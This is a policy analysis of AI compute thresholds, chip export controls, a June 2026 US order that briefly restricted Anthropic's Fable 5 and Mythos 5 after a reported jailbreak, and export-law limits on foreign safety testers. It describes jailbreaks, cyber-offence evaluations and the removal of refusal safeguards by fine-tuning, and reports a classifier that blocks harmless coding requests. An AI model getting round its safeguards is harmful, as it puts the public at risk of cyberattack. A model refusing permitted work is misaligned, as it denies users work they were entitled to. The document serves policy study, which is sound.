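Export controls only partly explain Chinese companies' shortage of chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. The controls have also had gaps. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and some Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad until the November rule.

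It is harder to show that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Gupta and Reddie cite Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, two strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with the controls. These models show what developers can do with weaker hardware, but American companies with plenty of chips also want efficiency, since it lets them train a better model for the same money.

Chip scarcity may even slow research into training efficiency. Epoch AI notes that developers with less computing power find it harder to run experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. A company limited to small runs would benefit least from these changes.

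Chip scarcity gives developers a clearer incentive to use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot attributes its Kimi K3 model's gains to a new architecture. Distillation would also save money for a company with plenty of chips, but it is more useful to one that cannot buy them. It also distorts a compute threshold, because a count of the new model's training operations leaves out the operations used to train the original.

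### How quickly a capability falls below a threshold

If the computation needed for a given capability shrinks at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years = log(operations needed today / threshold) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

A capability that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26, California's threshold, after one year if efficiency improves threefold each year. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, reaching the threshold would take log 3 / log 6 = 0.61 years, or about seven months.

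| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to fall to 10^26 | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 37 months |
| 6 times | 7 months | 23 months |
| 20 times | 4 months | 14 months |
| 60 times | 3 months | 10 months |

Researchers disagree widely about which row is right. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and fits a line to how that minimum fell over time. The rates varied between levels, and the average of about 60× per year depends on subjective weights.

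A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought a 60-fold annual gain was too high, but that a threefold gain was too low for developers who are catching up. Estimates based on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, leave out distillation and later refinement. The data show gains of 16 to 26 times a year at some levels of capability, which the same commenter considered reasonable or slightly high. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

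A fixed threshold weakens gradually. The leading companies use their efficiency gains to build more capable models, so the threshold still covers the newest ones. But it stops covering last year's capabilities, because later developers can reproduce them with less computation. If a model could help someone build a weapon in 2026, an equally capable model in 2027 is just as dangerous, even if it takes a third of the computation to train.

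### Open release and the regulator's reach

Most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Chip shortages may encourage this, because a company with few chips can let others pay to run its models. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that Meta pioneered open release in the United States without any such shortage. Free models also win users abroad, so Chinese companies would probably have published many of their models even if they had enough chips.

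Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor or block users or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. Removing them takes very little computation, and under the Commission's guidelines a person who alters a model becomes responsible for it only if the modification is significant.

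A Chinese developer whose model is well above the compute threshold can still escape California's heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028, so the heavier duties could not apply before 2029.

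Developers sometimes take precautions voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. No American regulator could have required or extended that delay.

### How far behind the open models are

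Several organisations measured the gap between Chinese or open-weight models and the American frontier in 2026. They generally compare a new model with older American ones and count the months since a comparable model came out.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In its simplest form:

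probability of success = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, gave the five subjects equal weight, and chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 13 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

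DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The two sets of tests differed most on problems the developer was unlikely to have seen. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one public mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%. *How far behind are open models?* similarly suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

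Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

| Measurement | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, overall | About 8 months |
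| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, so on that measure the gap had grown slightly. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had instead shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave 6 to 7 months. The tests differ too much to show a trend when compared with each other, but all the 2026 results in the table lie between four and eight months.

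### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The institutes ran ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

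The second test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

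The institutes called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes also tested the American models with some safeguards turned off. A criminal cannot easily get those versions, but anyone can download Kimi K3, so the practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than the gap in scores.

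The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. If so, models that save computation by copying other models might lag most in the skills that safety rules address, perhaps because American companies block many of the answers that would teach those skills. GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall.

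### Whether these models are below the thresholds

The assessments measured capability, and a model's training computation often has to be estimated. A common approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Epoch AI speculated that GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, had 200 billion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold.

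Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but very large models usually use only a fraction of them for each token. If Kimi K3 used a tenth, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk, but not enough for California's law to cover the model. If it used a fifth, the total would be almost exactly 10^26, which is California's threshold. The fractions and the token count are assumptions, but they show how hard it can be for an outsider to tell whether California's law applies.

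As a rough check based on the measured gaps, suppose an American model needs 3 × 10^26 operations and a Chinese developer matches it six months later. If training efficiency triples each year, the second model needs 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and if it improves sixfold, 1.2 × 10^26. Both are still above California's threshold of 10^26. If efficiency improves sixtyfold, the second model needs only 3.9 × 10^25. The critics' argument therefore depends on fast efficiency gains in California's case, and it is weak for now against the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower and is exceeded in all three cases.

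### What scarcity still prevents

Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese developers still need chips despite gains in efficiency. After the November rule, The Business Times carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the rule could delay the model into 2027.

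Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while limits on rented chips affect the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the effect would vary by company because Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei's chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months.

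These are forecasts, and some come from people inside companies that would like the rule relaxed, but an older estimate is consistent with them. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation had erased roughly half of that lead. If that is right, closing off distillation would do more for the lead than many further chip rules.

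Effective export controls help compute thresholds by keeping the largest training runs at companies that American and European regulators can reach, and by delaying foreign models that would match theirs. But the controls also change which models appear in the meantime. While GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, was held up, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. With the same training data and the same share of parameters in use, GLM-5.4 would take about a quarter as many operations to train as GLM-5.5. Z.ai released it four days after the November rule took effect, so that rule can't have prompted the design, although earlier controls may have.

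### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Governments could test what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated benchmarks for capabilities that could be used as weapons, which would also guide changes to export-control thresholds. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can test a model's cyber skills within a week of release. But the process is often slower. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

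A capability test also comes late because it needs a finished model, and someone must first decide which models to test. Regulators would therefore probably still use computation as a first filter. Export officials have even less choice about relying on computation, because a chip has no dangerous capability of its own to test. If safety laws moved to capability tests, they would no longer share a common measure with export controls.

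Company size is easier to check, and a revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance. But it can also exempt a developer with one of the world's strongest open-weight models, as Z.ai's accounts show. A test based on compute spending might cover more such companies, but efficiency gains would weaken it just as they weaken a compute threshold.

One option is to keep compute thresholds and revise them regularly. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. To keep covering the same capability, California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to 3.3 × 10^25 if efficiency tripled in a year, or to 1.7 × 10^25 if it rose sixfold. If efficiency rose sixtyfold each year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.7 ×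 10^24 after the first year, and a legislature that acted only on annual recommendations would always be far behind.

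## The June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two AI models because of their capabilities, regardless of how much computation had gone into training them. Officials had learned of a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. They ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), they were the first explicit limits the American government had placed on the release of a frontier model.

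### From launch to shutdown

Some reports confuse Mythos 5 with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers did. This programme, Project Glasswing, soon added about 40 more American companies. Herrera and Nolan report that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

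Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as an upgrade of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack). It says Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

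The US government tested Fable 5 before its release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government also approved the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five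 more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes about 24 hours of efforts to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says officials phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by 10 p.m.

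### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order required "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could still use the models, but the deemed-export rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A French engineer in San Francisco needed a licence, as did a bank in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

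Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Internet and billing addresses give at best a rough location, and sorting by location would have let in a German student in Boston and shut out an American in Berlin. Even a passport check would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents and people granted asylum.

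Business customers had the same problem with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic suspended access for all users.

Officials seem to have intended the order to take the models offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively required this, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. A licence rule for foreigners was thus used to withdraw a product at home, which is not the purpose of export law.

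### The legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the letter relied on two provisions. One of them, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries, including China and Russia.

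BIS has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies about sales to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found nothing new in the form of the June letter but called its breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq lists several ways the letter went further than earlier controls.

The order treated the model itself as the controlled item. The unenforced Diffusion Rule had covered model weights. ECRA defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, such as the design needed to make a chip. The letter did not identify any controlled item for which Fable 5 was necessary.

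The letter also treated use of a hosted model as an export. A customer of Fable 5 sends text to a data centre and gets text back, while the weights stay there. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no software or technology, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. BIS did not issue its general rule on remote access to chips until five months after the letter.

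Finally, Lutnick used a provision about particular countries to require licences worldwide. A British hospital needed a licence because Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain the model. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the concern, but they know of no precedent for such a wide requirement.

There is a reasonable argument for treating access as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that officials increasingly regard access to a powerful model as a strategically significant transfer. A foreign agency that gets a working attack out of Fable 5 gains the same advantage wherever the weights are stored. On Mayer Brown's narrower reading, BIS wanted to control only the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in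 general. But the order covered every use of both models, including harmless ones.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn it.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

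Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported that he wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One told Fox Business that the company had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (Semafor, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about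 Chinese access*).

Anthropic's own warnings made the government's position easier to defend. The company had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, but it considered Fable 5 different because of its safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who commented that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

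Anthropic's reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get a specific kind of answer out of a model, and universal ones, which open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said Amazon's jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, AISI and others. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

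Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration of an exploit.

These results come from a company with a great deal to lose, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter to the government supporting Anthropic's position. The government also ran tests, according to Axios, but has not published results that would address the comparison. Officials may have feared that a variation of Amazon's technique would unlock abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities, and outsiders have no government evidence to check that claim against.

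Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that description.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. The concern about the South Korean company and the calls from Amazon and others could plausibly have motivated the order on security grounds alone, but they do not explain why officials acted against only one developer.

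### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. The heads of the agencies involved then approved the changes one by one.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved American institutions at more than 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable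 5, but it could return earlier because officials knew exactly who would get it.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July.

Three things had changed by then, according to Anthropic and Lutnick. First, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already refused many probably harmless requests so that a small failure in its safeguards would not expose anything dangerous. Anthropic said that Amazon's jailbreak had only got the model to answer requests within this safety margin. The new classifier blocks still more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. *Redeploying Fable 5* presents this as a drawback of the fix, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users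 soon complained about it.

The government had also done more testing. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had found the first changes insufficient. Both can be true only if the government wanted even stronger safeguards, at least against this technique.

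The third change was a set of commitments about the future. Anthropic promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies and the government on a shared, voluntary standard

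Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes similar commitments in stricter terms. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, although the order had covered only the first two. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes the passage in which Commerce reserves the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

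This arrangement reaches beyond the licence rule. From 30 June, Anthropic legally needed no licence to export Mythos 5, but the company said it was still coordinating with the government before giving access to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

At the government's request, OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without any public export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it called the limit a short-term step.

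### An export power used to judge a safeguard

Section 744.22 concerns who might obtain an item and what they would use it for. The new classifier changed what users could get from Fable 5 but did not restrict who could use it, since people all over the world had access again from 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick explained the withdrawal by referring to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. But officials had spent two weeks considering whether the safeguard was good enough.

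The two questions overlap, because foreign intelligence services have less to gain from Fable 5 if it reveals less. But by that reasoning, a flaw in the safeguards of any capable American model becomes an export matter, because a foreign agent can always try to open an account. BIS would have a general power to decide whether AI models are safe enough to offer, although Congress has never debated what standard it should apply.

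Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about that standard on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them in the same way. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what the criteria were for ending the restrictions. Their other question was whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. When the controls ended, Fox Business reported that it was still unclear which specific changes had satisfied the officials.

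In July, Anthropic and its partners were drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two measures. Anthropic helped write the scale after the event, so it is hardly neutral, but a government could publish a similar scale and apply it to every developer.

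Export law also allows more public methods than a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that worry it and list them under a temporary classification, 0Y521, so that all developers would know which models need a licence. Just Security suggests public guidance on the threat and how to remove it.

Officials can fairly say they had few other options. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, waiting for a public rule would have left it open for months. The executive order of 2 June offered only voluntary testing. Just Security concedes that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have no alternative to one-off private directives. Officials used an export power partly because there was no federal safety rule.

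The order also interfered with other aims of export policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) contrasts it with the programme the administration has run since 2025 to sell allies packages of American AI infrastructure and models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it took the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence.

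### What a safety rule would have asked

California's SB 53 was the only new American frontier safety law in force in June. After Amazon's report, the only issue under the law would have been whether Anthropic was following its own risk framework. No state official could have ordered the company to withdraw the model for having safeguards that were too weak.

The jailbreak may not have counted as serious under the law, because officials feared that human attackers would use Fable 5 as a tool, not that the model would attack without human oversight. Nobody had reported any harm, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report the finding as a critical safety incident.

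| Question | Commerce order of June 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safeguards? | Commerce, with CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | The developer, under its own framework |
| What is the standard? | None published | What the developer's published framework promises |
| What follows from a narrow jailbreak? | A licence requirement, and in practice a shutdown | Whatever the framework provides; a report to the state only for a critical incident |
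| What does the public see? | Official posts and leaked letters | The framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| What is the penalty? | Criminal and civil penalties under ECRA | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU AI Act comes closer to what Anthropic said it wanted. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. But the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, after the June order.

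Anthropic could obey both the order and SB 53 by switching the models off, so the two did not contradict each other. But they conflicted over who decides which safeguards are adequate, because California leaves that decision to the developer and Commerce made it itself.

Export controls may also discourage the disclosures that safety rules depend on, both developers' candid accounts of their models' dangers and outsiders' reports of flaws. After the June order, a developer has reason to worry that a frank risk assessment will support another one, and a company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model has to consider that reporting it could take the model away from its own customers. Nobody has shown that companies have become less open as a result. Anthropic has invited more reports by starting a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. But Business Standard's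 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its share prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

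## Safety testing and research by foreign nationals

The June order treated a foreign national's use of Fable 5 as an export. Even without such an order, a safety test can count as an export if a foreign national reads model answers that contain controlled technical information. That person may work for a government body abroad, such as Britain's AISI, or for the developer in San Francisco.

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities try to get the kind of answers that export law restricts. The test releases no restricted information if the model only refuses or makes mistakes when asked about chemical weapons. But a correct, detailed answer reveals a danger and may also mean that the developer has made an unlicensed export.

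### When an answer counts as controlled technology

Two sets of American rules could apply. The EAR cover the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about weapons and other defence articles. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of rules define controlled information by its content. On that view, a design for a missile guidance system needs the same permission whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

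The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It asked them about several categories of defence articles and worked with an expert who used to classify such items for the State Department. Every model responded to plain questions, without any jailbreak, with information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. But nobody built anything from the answers to see if they were correct, and outsiders cannot check the institute's judgement because it keeps the categories secret for security reasons.

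Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, which covers much of what a model writes. The institute replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The second argument is weaker, because it hardly matters that a model gave instructions in private if they are already in a public textbook.

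The institute considers the company that runs the model to be the exporter, because the company decides who gets access. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. But neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, according to Just Security, so a developer planning a test has to guess whether the agencies agree with the institute.

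### A chemical test, step by step

Suppose a developer in San Francisco asks AISI to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent. The test might go as follows.

| Step | What changes hands | Could it be a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer opens an account for AISI | Use of the model over a network | Not under BIS's older advice on remote software; yes under an order like June's |
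| 2. For deeper tests, the developer sends a copy of the model | Model weights | Yes, if a licence rule or letter covers the weights |
| 3. Specialists write the questions and a marking guide | Expert answers | Yes, if an American specialist sends controlled details |
| 4. AISI questions the model | The model's answers | Yes, if they contain controlled information |
| 5. AISI asks outside chemists to mark the answers | Transcripts | Possibly, to each new reader's country |
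| 6. AISI reports to the developer | Transcripts and a summary | Yes, if the developer shows controlled details to a foreign employee |
| 7. AISI publishes its scores | Percentages | Normally no |

The fourth step is the hardest to manage, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write. The answer might be a laboratory procedure in a biological test or working attack code in a cyber test. Testers also often use versions with some safeguards turned off, as in the Kimi K3 assessment, so they see answers that a member of the public would not.

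Checking every answer before the tester reads it would be very slow. An expert typically needs hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, according to Just Security. If AISI ran 500 questions ten times each and an expert spent two hours on each answer, the review would take 10,000 hours, or more than five working years.

The rules also depend on the recipient's nationality and location. In Just Security's examples, sending information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. For many kinds of information, sharing with British staff in London is probably closer to the Canadian case, but testing for weapons capabilities is likely to produce the most tightly controlled kinds.

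A separate rule covers chemical and biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that it applies if an exporter has "knowledge" that an item will help someone develop, produce or use these weapons. An ordinary AISI test should fall outside this rule because its purpose is to prevent such use. The developer would face greater legal risk if it had reason to think that a tester would pass on the model's answers.

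Developers face the same risks with their own staff, who use internal models that are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The share who count as foreign persons under the EAR must be smaller, since many of these researchers are citizens or permanent residents. But a ban on foreign staff would hurt developers, as Anthropic found when the June order shut its foreign employees out of two models. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

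### AISI's access in 2026

AISI lost early access to at least one important American model in September 2026. No published evidence shows that export law was the reason.

The institute has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2023, and the British government has usually said little about which models. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether other developers had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

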